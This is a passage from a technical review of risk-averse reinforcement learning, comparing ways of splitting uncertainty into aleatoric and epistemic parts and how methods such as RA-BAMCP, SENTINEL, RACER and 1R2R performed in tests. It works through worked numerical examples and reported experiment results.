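Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used distributional reinforcement learning instead. Each network, with weights θ, outputs N quantile values y₁ to y_N of the return. The two parts are

$$\text{epistemic} = \mathbb{E}_i\big[\mathrm{Var}_\theta(y_i)\big], \qquad \text{aleatoric} = \mathrm{Var}_i\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[y_i]\big)$$

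The program estimates epistemic uncertainty by measuring how much the networks disagree about each quantile and averaging this over the quantiles. It estimates aleatoric uncertainty by averaging the networks' distributions quantile by quantile and taking the variance of the result.

These terms also sum to the total variance, but they divide it differently. If we treat H1 and H2 as two networks with two quantiles each, the lower quantile is 10 or 4 and the upper one is 30 or 12, depending on the network.

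| How the variance is divided | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|
| By hypothesis, as Depeweg and colleagues do | 36 | 58 |
| By quantile, as Clements and colleagues do | 45 | 49 |

The difference of 9 comes from disagreement about how large the noise is. The 9 counts as noise when we divide by hypothesis and as ignorance when we divide by quantile. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) notes that the two kinds of uncertainty often interact in engineering problems, and this is a simple example.

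An agent that maximises epistemic CVaR should divide by hypothesis, because its objective depends only on the expected return under each hypothesis. Suppose an action always returns 20 if H1 is true, and returns 0 or 40 with equal probability if H2 is true. Its expected return is 20 either way. Dividing by quantile nevertheless gives the action an epistemic variance of 100, so an agent that penalised this variance might avoid an action whose expected return it knows exactly.

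Dividing by quantile works better for networks that have barely begun to learn. Suppose each network has 50 quantile outputs, and each output is an independent random guess with the same mean and a variance of 25. The networks have learned nothing, so all the uncertainty should be epistemic, and the quantile method gives 25 epistemic and 0 aleatoric. Dividing by network gives 0.5 epistemic and 24.5 aleatoric, because it counts the scatter among one network's outputs as aleatoric. Clements and colleagues therefore call the variance of a single network's quantiles a biased estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. It is biased relative to their definition, though its average over networks is exactly the aleatoric term in the law of total variance.

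Training many networks is expensive, so Clements and colleagues use two, A and B:

$$\text{epistemic} \approx \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[(y_i^A - y_i^B)^2\big], \qquad \text{aleatoric} \approx \mathrm{Cov}_i\big(y_i^A,\ y_i^B\big)$$

The covariance keeps only the spread that both networks share. Both estimates are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average over many random pairs of networks, but a single pair can be far off. In the example, two randomly drawn networks match the same hypothesis half the time, which gives an epistemic estimate of 0. Otherwise the estimate is 90. These average to the true value of 45, but every pair is off by 45. Clements and colleagues show that the error shrinks as the number of quantiles grows if the outputs are uncorrelated, but that assumption is doubtful for outputs of the same network.

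Both networks also learn from a training target that includes the estimated return from the next state. If A and B learn from the same estimate, they can agree closely even when it is wrong. Clements and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures only "one-step" uncertainty, which they consider good enough for finding actions the agent has rarely tried. Caution about a wrong reward requires measuring uncertainty over more than one step, since the harm may come many steps after the choice that leads to it.

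### Bootstrapped data and its limits

Bootstrapping gives each member of an ensemble its own random sample of the data. With ten rewards, for example, each member might get ten draws with replacement, so that some rewards appear twice and others not at all. Epistemic uncertainty is then the variation in the members' estimates that comes from their different samples. Eriksson and colleagues use a bootstrapped ensemble in SENTINEL to represent epistemic uncertainty about the model, and each member learns a categorical distribution of returns to represent aleatoric uncertainty.

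Resampling cannot add unrecorded outcomes. If a robot has crossed a patch of ice five times without falling, every resample contains only safe crossings, and ensemble members that estimate the risk by counting falls all arrive at zero. Similarly, if no demonstration or comparison involves a vase, resampling creates no disagreement about vases. Members that start from different random weights may still disagree about them, but the amount of disagreement does not necessarily reflect how wrong the learned reward could be.

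Small ensembles can miss unlikely hypotheses. Suppose an action is harmful under hypotheses with a total posterior probability of 10%. Even if the members are independent draws from the posterior, an ensemble of five has a 59% chance of missing all of these hypotheses, and an ensemble of ten has a 35% chance. Ten members are also too few for a tail fraction of 0.05, because CVaR is then the lowest of the ten values, and one badly trained network can determine the policy.

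Ensemble members trained on shared data or with shared layers tend to make the same mistakes. If each member's error has variance v and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the expected variance among the members is (1 − ρ)v. With a correlation of 0.9, this is only a tenth of each member's error variance, so it understates the ensemble's uncertainty.

A misspecified model causes a different problem. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests* (2020) distinguishes uncertainty about whether the right type of model has been chosen from uncertainty about how well the fitted model approximates the best one of its type. An ensemble of similar networks measures mainly the second kind. Suppose an ensemble of reward models describes floors only by colour, and people object to robots crossing wool rugs but don't mind cotton ones of the same colour. The labels for red floors then vary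 with the material, which the models cannot represent. As data accumulate, the models' predictions converge on the average label, and the remaining variation is counted as noise. The estimated epistemic uncertainty falls towards zero even though the predictions are still wrong for every red wool rug.

### A correction for ensembles that agree too much

Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, deal with ensembles whose members agree on a wrong value. If all members start with the same weights, or training pulls them together, the variance among them is zero however large their common error. The paper therefore also measures the distance from the ensemble to the training target Θ:

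$$\mathbb{E}_{i,\theta}\big[(\Theta - y_i)^2\big] = (\Theta - \bar y)^2 + \hat E + \hat A$$

Here ȳ is the average over all members and quantiles, and Ê and Â are the epistemic and aleatoric terms of Clements and colleagues. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues define the target epistemic uncertainty, E_δ, as the sum of Ê and the squared distance.

They use it to choose which stored experiences an agent should learn from again. Standard prioritised replay favours experiences with a large gap between prediction and target, so it keeps returning to noisy ones that have nothing more to teach. The new method, UPER, gives each experience the priority

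$$p = \frac12 \log\left(1 + \frac{E_\delta}{\hat A}\right)$$

The formula comes from considering a single measurement of an unknown quantity. If the quantity is normally distributed with variance E and the measurement noise is normal with variance A, the measurement lowers the quantity's variance to EA/(E + A). The logarithm is the resulting fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty computed from probabilities. With E = 4, the priority is 0.80 when A = 1 and 0.02 when A = 100.

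The first test was a choice among five options with the same average reward of 2 but different amounts of noise, with standard deviations from 0.1 to 2.1. Over ten runs, UPER learned the averages more accurately than standard replay or a rule based on how often each option had been sampled. It was almost as accurate as a rule that used the true error, which is not normally available to an agent. In a small grid with noisy rewards near the start and a larger, certain reward at the end, standard replay concentrated on the noisy cells, while UPER favoured later parts of the route.

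The largest test covered 57 Atari games with three runs per game. The agent had ten output heads that shared their lower layers. Each head predicted a full set of quantiles and learned from a random half of the stored experiences. UPER had a higher median score throughout training than the other methods, including an otherwise identical ensemble with standard priorities. It did much better in Asterix and Chopper Command and somewhat worse in Breakout and Krull. In a separate timing test on Pong, the ensemble took 12% longer per iteration than a single quantile network on a GPU and 60% longer on a CPU. These results show that the estimates help an agent choose what to learn from, but not that the split is accurate in Atari, where the true epistemic uncertainty is unknown.

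The correction would also cause trouble in a risk measure. The target Θ for one experience is a noisy sample, so even when the ensemble's average is exactly right, the squared distance to the target averages out to the noise variance. The target epistemic uncertainty of a noisy action therefore never reaches zero. This does little harm in replay, because dividing by the aleatoric uncertainty largely cancels it. But an agent that subtracted the target epistemic uncertainty from its score as a penalty for ignorance would keep penalising noisy actions even after learning their average values. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues found that this quantity worked poorly as a priority on its own, which they attribute to some uncertainty being harder to reduce than the rest.

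### Is the distinction real?

Some researchers doubt that there is a correct split to estimate. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) explain that engineers call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller thinks more data or a better model might reduce it, and aleatory otherwise. The label therefore depends on the modeller's choices. Rigter and colleagues treated delays at traffic lights as luck, but a taxi with a data link to the traffic control centre could predict many of them. Adding a variable for the rug's material would likewise let the reward model learn what it now treats as noise.

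In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) repeat an example of a weather forecaster who may be certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or unsure about an estimate of 20%. They add that the source of uncertainty may be irrelevant to an agent forced to decide. Someone who must choose now whether to take an umbrella needs only the overall probability. A joint CVaR agent treats a single episode the same way. In a report on nuclear safety analysis, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) cites the view that an ambiguous label is unimportant if it doesn't affect what a study implies for decisions. By that standard, the label matters to a nested agent because it can change the agent's choice.

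Bickford Smith and colleagues make the most detailed criticism in machine learning in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024). They argue that researchers use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many different quantities. For instance, *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) measures aleatoric uncertainty by a variance, but epistemic uncertainty by the entropy of a distribution over the model's predicted parameters. The two numbers have no common scale, so they cannot be added.

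Bickford Smith and colleagues start from a decision and its loss function instead. They define uncertainty as the loss an agent expects if it acts as well as its beliefs allow. The reducible part is the expected fall in this loss after unlimited new data. This part depends on the loss function, the learning method and how the agent collects data.

For the action that returns 20 under H1, and 0 or 40 under H2, the loss function determines how much of the uncertainty is reducible. With squared error, the uncertainty is the variance, which is 200 now. After the agent learns the true hypothesis, the variance will be 0 or 400, which still averages 200, so none of it is reducible. With a logarithmic loss, the uncertainty is the entropy, which falls from 1.5 bits to an average of 0.5 bits, so two-thirds of it is reducible.

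They also tested the usual estimate of the reducible part, the entropy of the overall prediction minus the average entropy under each setting of the parameters. They used very simple models with exact calculations, which were certain to find the truth given unlimited data. The estimate could still be far off after few observations, because a model that has seen little data is bad at simulating what it will see next. The error went away as data accumulated, but the early error is a problem for a cautious agent, which relies on the estimate most when data are scarce. The estimate was still useful for choosing which data to collect.

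A defender of the distinction can accept much of this. *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2* gives a practical reason to separate the two kinds: an analyst can then look for ways to reduce the epistemic part with more information. Bickford Smith and colleagues want to replace the terms, but their framework still separates uncertainty that data could resolve from uncertainty that data could not.

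For rewards, however, checking whether uncertainty can be reduced is not enough to tell which kind it is. If an agent will only see demonstrations that avoid ponds, it cannot reduce its uncertainty about the harm of entering one. Treating that uncertainty as luck would still be a mistake, because the owner's opinion of ponds is the same in every episode. The phase of a traffic light, by contrast, changes from trip to trip, even if a better-equipped taxi could know it. When choosing where to apply a risk measure, a designer should therefore also ask whether the same unknown fact affects every episode.

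### What a wrong split does to the policy

The lottery and the shortcut illustrate the consequences. The lottery's risk comes from chance, while the shortcut's comes from uncertainty about the reward hypothesis. The safe action again gives a reward of 10, and the tail fraction is 0.1.

Suppose an ensemble has ten members, each trained on a single draw of the lottery. Nine predict 20 and one predicts −40. An agent using epistemic CVaR scores the lottery at −40 instead of 14 and takes the safe action, which lowers its average return by 4 per episode. More draws per member would correct this, unless the estimate of epistemic uncertainty still includes noise, as the distance to a noisy target does.

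The opposite error, treating epistemic uncertainty as aleatoric, is more dangerous. Suppose every member of the ensemble predicts that the shortcut gives a reward of 20 with probability 0.9 and −40 with probability 0.1. Because the members agree, the agent calculates no epistemic risk and scores the shortcut at 14, the same as the lottery. For a hundred uses of the shortcut, it estimates that the worst tenth of totals averages about 1,070, but the correct figure is −4,000. A reward model can make this error when people who want different things give conflicting labels and the model treats the conflict as noise.

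If an agent that is cautious only about luck counts ignorance as noise, it may avoid the shortcut and so gain some accidental protection against a wrong reward, but it can also misjudge actions it has rarely tried. In a small test by Clements and colleagues, an agent with the biased noise estimate took longer to find the safe path and fell off a cliff more often during training than one with the unbiased estimate. Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis (2023), in *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Exploration*, subtract a variance they call aleatory, but the distribution behind it also includes uncertainty about the parameters, so an agent with this rule is cautious about both kinds of uncertainty.

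Such errors affect a joint agent less. If it estimates the overall distribution of returns correctly, confusing epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty doesn't change its choice in a single episode. Over many episodes, though, it also needs to know which risks repeat.

A designer can partly check how a learner splits its uncertainty by collecting more data on an action. Disagreement among the ensemble members should shrink, while the estimated noise should settle at a stable value. The check is only partial because the reward model that ignores what rugs are made of would pass it, even though some of what that model treats as noise depends on the material.

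## How do algorithms handle both kinds together, and what did tests show?

The algorithms that combine the two kinds of risk aversion treat the reward as known and the dynamics as uncertain. Some also estimate rewards, but from true rewards recorded by the agent or in its dataset, so no agent in these tests pursues the wrong goal. The tests can still show what an agent gains by being cautious about what it doesn't know as well as about chance.

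### Caution about the model alone

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis excluded aleatoric risk from their objective, which is the entropic risk of the expected return across possible models of the environment. They argue that this suits applications like autonomous driving, where the system is nearly deterministic and most uncertainty comes from missing information.

For small problems, they use a form of backward induction that keeps a separate table of values Q for each model i. In each state, the agent picks the action with the highest average utility across the models:

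$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_b \sum_i p_i\, U\big(Q_i(s,b)\big), \qquad U(x) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}e^{\beta x}$$

It then uses that action's value under each model to compute the values of earlier states. The result is approximate because the algorithm applies the utility only to the remaining reward, while the objective concerns the whole return. Suppose two models are equally likely and β = −0.1. Before the agent's choice, it earns 0 under model A and 20 under model B. It can then choose X, which adds 10 under A and nothing under B, or Y, which adds nothing under A and 12 under B. Over the whole episode, X scores 13.8 and Y scores 6.5, because X makes up for the poor start under A. But the algorithm picks Y, because X scores 3.8 and Y scores 4.3 on the remaining reward alone.

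For larger problems, the algorithm uses a policy gradient that weights each sampled model in proportion to exp(βJ), where J is the current policy's expected return in that model. If four equally likely models give expected returns of 12, 9, 5 and 2, then at β = −0.1 their weights are 14%, 19%, 28% and 38%. Every model gets some weight, whereas CVaR would ignore the models above its threshold. The algorithm has to estimate each J from a limited number of simulated episodes. Noise in the estimate raises the average of exp(βJ), so a model with more variable outcomes gets more weight than it should.

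One experiment tested backward induction in a grid world where stepping into water carries a penalty of 10 and ends the episode. Across about 100 runs, the risk-averse and risk-neutral agents behaved almost identically, with only a small difference in how often they fell into the water. The agents could observe the results of their moves, so their uncertainty about the model shrank as they learned.

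The policy gradient was tested on an investment problem in which the agent decides when to accept an offer that rises or falls at random. The agents using CVaR or β = −0.001 were overly cautious, while those using β = −0.01 and β = −0.1 behaved much like a standard risk-neutral agent. The β results are the opposite of what was expected, since caution should increase as β moves away from zero. Differences between training runs may explain the results better than risk aversion does.

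### Planning against an adversary

Rigter and colleagues' algorithm, RA-BAMCP (risk-averse Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning), maximises joint CVaR. The agent starts with a prior over transition functions and updates its beliefs during the episode. It plans by simulating a game against an adversary, using the running tail fraction y from Chow and colleagues' method.

As in that method, after each action the adversary multiplies the probability of each possible next state by a factor of at most 1/y, and y is then multiplied by the factor for the state that occurs. Here, however, the original probabilities are averages over the agent's current beliefs, so the factors can represent a bad model, bad luck or both.

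One of the paper's tests shows how this works. A car crosses a map with four types of road, each with its own unknown probabilities of a fast, medium or slow journey. Under the prior, the average probabilities are 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6 for every type, which gives these expected times for one section:

| Road | Fast | Medium | Slow | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 1 | 2 | 18 | 4.3 |
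| Main road | 2 | 4 | 13 | 4.7 |
| Street | 4 | 5 | 11 | 5.6 |
| Lane | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7.2 |

With a tail fraction of 0.2, the adversary can multiply the probability of a slow highway section by 5, raising it from 1/6 to 5/6. If the section is slow, y becomes 1 and the adversary can do nothing more. It could instead use a factor of 2.5, which would leave y at 0.5 and let it double a probability later. A slow section also raises the agent's estimate of the chance that the next highway section will be slow from 17% to 41%. The expected time rises to 8.3, so even a lane is now faster on average.

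The full game is too large to solve, so RA-BAMCP uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many games and concentrates on promising moves. It runs 100,000 simulations before the first real move and 25,000 before each later one. In each simulation, it follows the branches explored so far, favouring actions that look good for the agent and factors that look bad for it. It also gives some weight to options it has rarely tried. When it reaches a new branch, it plays out the rest of the game with a simpler policy and uses the result to update the estimates along the path.

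The adversary can choose among infinitely many sets of factors, so the program starts with one and gradually adds others. After N visits to a point in the tree, it considers about N to the power 0.2 of them, which is 4 after 1,000 visits and 10 after 100,000. To choose each new set, it fits a statistical model to the results so far and picks the one that could plausibly be worst for the agent. Choosing sets at random worked less well, even with twice as many simulations. In the driving test at a tail fraction of 0.03, random choice lowered CVaR from 23.5 to 16.1 and raised the mean return from 29.6 to 36.9. A weak adversary makes the agent underestimate its risk and take more chances than the designer intended.

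The error that Hau and colleagues found in the running tail fraction also affects this game, so even an unlimited search might not find the best policy. The test scores below don't depend on the game being exact, because Rigter and colleagues measured them over 2,000 simulated episodes per agent, drawing a transition function from the prior for each episode.

### What the average model leaves out

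Rigter and colleagues included a baseline that maximises CVaR on the prior's average model, to see what epistemic caution adds. The baseline treats this average as the true model, so it accounts only for aleatoric risk.

In their betting game, an agent starts with 10 units of money and has six chances to bet. The prior puts the average probability of winning at 10/11, but the true probability could be much lower. On the average model, each bet has a 9.1% chance of losing, regardless of earlier results. Under the prior, a loss is evidence that the game is unfavourable, so the chance of winning the next bet drops to 45%. The probability of three losses in a row is 0.08% on the average model and 3.5% under the prior.

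At a tail fraction of 0.03, RA-BAMCP had a CVaR of 9.98 and a mean of 10.00, so it hardly bet. The baseline did bet, and had a mean of 15.72 but a CVaR of 0.00. Since money can't go below zero, the baseline lost everything in at least about 3% of episodes. Rigter and colleagues explain that the average model underestimates the probability of losing repeatedly.

At a tail fraction of 0.2, RA-BAMCP and the baseline nearly tied, with CVaRs of 20.09 and 19.33 and standard errors of about 1 each. Both agents now bet, and the difference between the two descriptions of the game mattered much less.

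In the driving test at a tail fraction of 0.2, the gap was wide again, but the other agents make it harder to interpret:

| Agent | CVaR at tail fraction 0.2 | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| RA-BAMCP, set to 0.2 | 27.76 ± 0.24 | 38.33 |
| Average model, set to 0.2 | 20.42 ± 0.44 | 36.64 |
| Average model, set to 0.03 | 26.11 ± 0.16 | 30.13 |
| Risk-neutral learner | 21.46 ± 0.47 | 50.16 |

The spreads are standard errors. RA-BAMCP and the baseline set to 0.2 had similar means, but RA-BAMCP did much better on its bad journeys. However, the baseline is at a disadvantage because it ignores uncertainty about the model when it calculates risk, and it never updates its beliefs, so it doesn't learn from a slow highway. The risk-neutral agent does learn, and even without risk aversion its CVaR was about as good as the baseline's. Some of RA-BAMCP's advantage may therefore come from learning during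 the episode.

Making the baseline more averse to aleatoric risk, by setting its tail fraction to 0.03, also raised its CVaR at 0.2 to 26.11 but lowered its mean by 6.5. Stronger aversion to aleatoric risk can thus partly make up for a lack of aversion to epistemic risk.

Optimising the right objective doesn't guarantee a good result either. A policy-gradient agent that optimised the same joint CVaR as RA-BAMCP reached only 2.90 in the betting game at a tail fraction of 0.03. Rigter and colleagues attribute this to the agent getting stuck in a local optimum. They did not test an agent that was cautious about the model but neutral about luck.

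### Ensembles in place of a prior

RA-BAMCP has to update its prior throughout the search tree, which limits it to simple priors and small problems. Neural network ensembles scale better.

Eriksson and colleagues' SENTINEL-K trains each of its K networks on a random third of the agent's experience. It treats each network as a hypothesis and scores actions by nested CVaR. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) instead pools its networks' distributions into one and takes a single CVaR, which is the joint form.

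Suppose that ten networks predict the return from taking a corner at speed. Nine predict 100 for certain, and the tenth predicts a 50% chance of rolling over and getting 0. With tail fractions of 0.1, the scores are:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Mean | 95 |
| Average of the ten CVaRs | 90 |
| CVaR of the pooled distribution (RACER) | 50 |
| CVaR of the ten CVaRs (SENTINEL-K) | 0 |

Something like this happened in a simulated rollover that Stachowicz and Levine examined. Only one network predicted the danger, so the mean prediction remained high, but the pooled CVaR dropped sharply. They call the difference between the average of the CVaRs and the pooled CVaR, which is 40 here, the "ensemble CVaR gap". They prove that this gap can't exceed the average distance between the networks' lower tails and the pooled tail. An action therefore isn't penalised for disagreement that is confined to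 good outcomes.

SENTINEL-K also weights its networks, on the grounds that some may be too optimistic or pessimistic. Let d be a measure of how far network i's distribution is from the ensemble average, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The paper gives the weight as

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\lambda d_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda d_j}}$$

According to the text, the weighting reduces the influence of networks far from the average, but the printed formula increases it. In the paper's example, three networks with divergences of 0.48, 0.92 and 0.74 receive weights of 0.26, 0.40 and 0.34 at λ = 1. Changing the sign of λ would give weights of 0.41, 0.27 and 0.32, which matches the text's description. The printed algorithm also multiplies each network's score by its weight before calculating the outer CVaR, when it should use the weights as probabilities.

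Even with the sign corrected, this kind of weighting is risky. Giving less weight to a network that disagrees with the others helps if that network is badly trained, but removes the warning if it is the only one that has detected a danger. Eriksson and colleagues tested several values of λ in a pole-balancing task and found the fewest falls at λ = 1, but the agents in that comparison were risk-neutral.

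RACER has two further safeguards for early training. It trains its networks to make more spread-out predictions for actions outside the range the agent currently uses, which lowers the CVaR of those actions. It also limits the car's speed at first and raises the limit only when doing so would improve the CVaR. This requires that some range of cautious behaviour, such as driving slowly, is known to be safe.

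### Which kind of caution prevented crashes?

Eriksson and colleagues tested a four-network version, SENTINEL-4, in a simulated highway with five lanes and ten other cars. An episode ended if there was a crash or after 40 time steps. They report the total number of crashes during training, averaged over 20 runs, with standard errors:

| Agent | Crashes |
|---|---|
| SENTINEL-4, nested CVaR | 341 ± 44 |
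| SENTINEL-4, additive CVaR | 646 ± 128 |
| SENTINEL-4, risk-neutral | 617 ± 100 |
| Single categorical network, risk-neutral | 840 ± 150 |
| VDQN, aleatoric CVaR | 871 ± 171 |
| VDQN, risk-neutral | 1,252 ± 170 |
| UA-DQN | 1,061 ± 14 |

VDQN is another distributional method, and UA-DQN is the agent that Clements and colleagues built on their variance estimates.

The three versions of SENTINEL-4 give the most informative comparison because they use the same kind of ensemble. The "additive" version only averages the networks' CVaRs, so it is risk-averse about chance outcomes but risk-neutral about disagreement between the networks. It crashed about as often as the risk-neutral version. Adding a CVaR across the networks cut crashes almost in half, which suggests that epistemic risk aversion caused the reduction.

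Eriksson and colleagues did not test an agent with only epistemic caution, so the results don't show whether the inner CVaR was needed. It might have contributed nothing, or it might help only in combination with the outer CVaR. They also did not test a joint CVaR agent, which could have shown whether two layers work better than one.

The comparison with the other methods is weaker evidence. The nested agent had far fewer crashes than the aleatoric VDQN agent, but the two also differ in how they learn and in whether they use an ensemble. An ensemble can help even without risk aversion. In the pole-balancing task, increasing the number of networks from one to eight reduced a risk-neutral agent's falls from 5,332 to 3,533, but made training about 35 times slower. On the highway, SENTINEL-4 took 3.4 times as long to train as the single categorical network.

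RACER's tests give a different picture of aleatoric caution. Stachowicz and Levine trained agents to drive a simulated off-road vehicle quickly without rolling over. They also tested a two-legged running robot called Cheetah, which failed if it did not stay upright. The table gives the mean number of failures in training over five runs, with standard deviations:

| Agent | Flat ground | Bumpy ground | Cheetah |
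|---|---|---|---|
| RACER | 69 ± 4 | 100 ± 9 | 11 ± 12 |
| RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 122 ± 17 | 165 ± 29 | 23 ± 19 |
| RACER without adaptive limits | 108 ± 9 | 152 ± 35 | 26 ± 6 |
| Soft actor-critic (SAC), risk-neutral | 287 ± 35 | 363 ± 56 | 152 ± 31 |

Removing the epistemic part of RACER increased rollovers by 77% on flat ground and 65% on bumpy ground. For the Cheetah, results varied too much between runs to tell whether removing it made a difference. Without the epistemic part, RACER still achieved about three-quarters of its full improvement over SAC in both driving tests. On the highway, by contrast, aleatoric risk aversion alone brought no improvement.

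The speed limits may explain part of this difference, since the version without epistemic uncertainty kept them. It had no ensemble-based warning, but it still started slowly and sped up only when its CVaR estimate improved. Again, no agent had only epistemic caution.

Results also depend on how an agent models randomness in returns. WCSAC, an earlier method, uses an aleatoric CVaR and assumes that returns are normally distributed. It had 253 rollovers on flat ground and 445 on bumpy ground, where it did worse than SAC. Rollovers form a small, separate cluster of very low returns, which a normal distribution cannot represent. Stachowicz and Levine also report that WCSAC's training was unstable.

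The safer RACER agents were also faster on flat ground, averaging 6.81 metres per second compared with 5.87 for SAC. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that having fewer failures leaves more of the networks' capacity for estimating ordinary returns. A tail fraction of 0.1 gave better performance than no risk aversion, but performance fell sharply at the more cautious settings of 0.05 and below.

The researchers also trained a real one-tenth-scale car on an outdoor figure-eight course. RACER failed twice during training, compared with four times for SAC. Two of SAC's failures happened at speeds above 2 metres per second, while none of RACER's did. RACER's final speed was 3.32 metres per second, 14% higher than SAC's. The test shows that the method works on a physical car, but there were so few failures that the simulations are better evidence of how much it improves safety.

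### Learning from a fixed dataset

All of these agents can learn by trying things out. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has only a fixed dataset, so it can't gather more data to reduce its ignorance. A learned model is often wrong about actions the data don't cover, and a risk-neutral agent will seek out actions whose results the model overestimates. This resembles exploiting a wrong reward, except that the error is in the predicted consequences.

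Earlier risk-averse methods dealt with the two problems separately. ORAAC restricts the policy so that it stays close to the data, and CODAC lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar actions. Both then use a distribution of returns to avoid bad luck. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, use a single risk measure for both purposes. Their algorithm, 1R2R, works as follows:

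1. Train an ensemble of models on the dataset and average their predictions.
2. Simulate short sequences of actions in the averaged model, making bad next states more likely at each step. With CVaR at a tail fraction of 0.1, for example, draw the next state from the worst tenth.
3. Add the simulated steps to the real data and train a policy on the mixture with an ordinary algorithm.

If the models disagree about an action, the averaged prediction is spread out and its worst tenth is bad. The same is true if the models agree that the outcome is highly random. Suppose that luck has standard deviation σ_A under every model, and that the models' mean predictions are normally distributed with standard deviation σ_E. If the value of the next state changes at a constant rate K near the overall mean, Rigter and colleagues show that its variance is

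$$K^2(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_E^2)$$

An action with σ_A = 3 and σ_E = 4 therefore gets the same penalty as one with σ_A = 4 and σ_E = 3.

A problem with one decision, where the action is a number, illustrates the effect. A risk-neutral agent chooses 1, which lies outside the data and has an unrealistically high predicted value. Within the data, 0.4 has the highest expected value, but its outcomes vary widely. With a tail fraction of 0.1, 1R2R chooses −0.35, which is within the data and has predictable outcomes. An agent that was cautious only about disagreement between the models would avoid 1 but would have no reason to avoid 0.4.

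1R2R uses dynamic risk, which applies the risk measure again at every step. Over a long episode, this affects the two kinds of uncertainty differently. Suppose that each of 100 steps adds a normally distributed reward with a standard deviation of 3, without discounting. At a tail fraction of 0.1, dynamic CVaR subtracts about 5.3 from the expected reward at each step, or about 530 in total. Static CVaR, applied once to the total return, subtracts about the same amount if the spread comes from a model error that repeats at every step. If the spread comes from independent luck, static CVaR subtracts only about 53, because good and bad steps largely cancel. If the aim is to protect the total return, dynamic CVaR is about right for the repeated error but ten times too severe for the luck.

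Rigter and colleagues report that their method performs well on deterministic benchmarks and beats existing methods on risk-averse objectives in random environments. Actions in a deterministic environment involve no luck, so good results there are mainly evidence that a risk measure can help keep a policy from exploiting errors in the model. Rigter's thesis also presents RAMBO, another solution to this problem, which trains the model to make pessimistic predictions for unfamiliar actions. RAMBO optimises worst-case expected returns, so it guards against errors in the model but not against bad luck.

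### Changing the level of caution during training

Agents that gather new data could become less cautious as they learn. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis suggested this as future work, and Wu and colleagues developed a way to do it in DRL-ORA. Their agent estimates the value of each action with an ensemble of network outputs, and the spread of these estimates represents epistemic uncertainty. A parameter α determines which part of the spread the risk measure ρ emphasises, and the agent adjusts α separately for each state and action.

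Let X_t be the ensemble's estimates at time t. The agent aims to minimise

$$\sum_t \big|\rho_\alpha(X_t) - \rho_\alpha(X_{t+1})\big|$$

At each step, the algorithm chooses the α that would have made this sum smallest so far, which is the level of caution at which its measured risk has changed least. Designers don't have to set a schedule in advance, and the level can fall in familiar situations while staying high in others.

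But a stable measure isn't necessarily suitable. Suppose three estimates change from 10, 20 and 60 to 10, 20 and 30. DRL-ORA's version of CVaR averages the highest estimates, so with α = 1/3 it falls by 30, from 60 to 30. With α = 1 it is the ordinary mean, which falls by only 10, from 30 to 20. The rule therefore favours α = 1, the risk-neutral setting, regardless of how much harm a mistake would do.

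Wu and colleagues report that DRL-ORA outperformed agents with fixed risk levels and agents with manually designed schedules in several kinds of task. Their opening pole-balancing example doesn't quite fit the argument that caution should fade with experience. The best schedule in that example raised the tail fraction from 0.1 to 0.9 and then lowered it to 0.1 again, so the agent was most cautious at the beginning and again at the end, when it had the most experience.

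## When the reward is uncertain, does the kind of risk aversion change what is learned?

The main experiments in which the agent does not know the reward come from Javed and colleagues, who compared PG-BROIL, their policy-gradient method for hedging across reward hypotheses, with risk-neutral methods and with RAIL, which is cautious about bad episodes under a single learned reward. PG-BROIL did best in every comparison, often by a wide margin, but the kind of risk aversion explains only part of its lead.

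### Tests with a given prior

In three of the tests, the agent starts with a list of reward hypotheses and their probabilities, so the results don't depend on how well it infers them.

The simplest is a version of CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole while moving along a track. The reward at each step is b times the cart's position, with the centre at 0. The seven hypotheses set b to −1, −0.8 and so on up to 0.2. One unit to the left of centre, the reward per step is 0.4 on average and −0.2 under the worst hypothesis. At the centre it is 0 under all of them. With the seven hypotheses equally likely and the paper's tail fraction of 0.05, the soft-robust objective is higher on the left if λ, the weight on the mean, is above 1/3, and higher at the centre if λ is below 1/3. As λ fell, the trained policies' mean return fell and their CVaR improved, as intended.

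In the second test, a simulated robot called a pointmass moves towards a goal. Each step costs it the squared distance to the goal, and grey regions along the way have an uncertain extra effect:

| Effect of a step in the grey region | −500 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The mean effect is −25 − 2 + 0 + 12 + 20 = +5. At a tail fraction of 0.1, the CVaR is (−25 − 2)/0.1 = −270. The paper's formula subtracts the effect from the reward, which would turn an effect of −500 into a bonus. But Javed and colleagues describe crossing as favourable on average with a small chance of being highly unfavourable, so the effects are counted as rewards here.

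An agent has a reason to avoid the grey region only if its risk measure covers the hypotheses about the reward. An agent with aleatoric CVaR uses the mean reward function, under which every grey step adds 5. This extra reward cannot make any episode worse, so even strong aversion to aleatoric risk does not make the region less attractive.

Javed and colleagues used a tail fraction of 0.04 for this test, so the tail contained only the −500 hypothesis. Under the soft-robust objective, a grey step is then worth 505λ − 500:

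| λ | Value of a grey step | Behaviour of the trained robot |
|---|---|---|
| High (1 in the calculation) | +5 | goes straight through |
| 0.45 | −273 | partly avoids the region |
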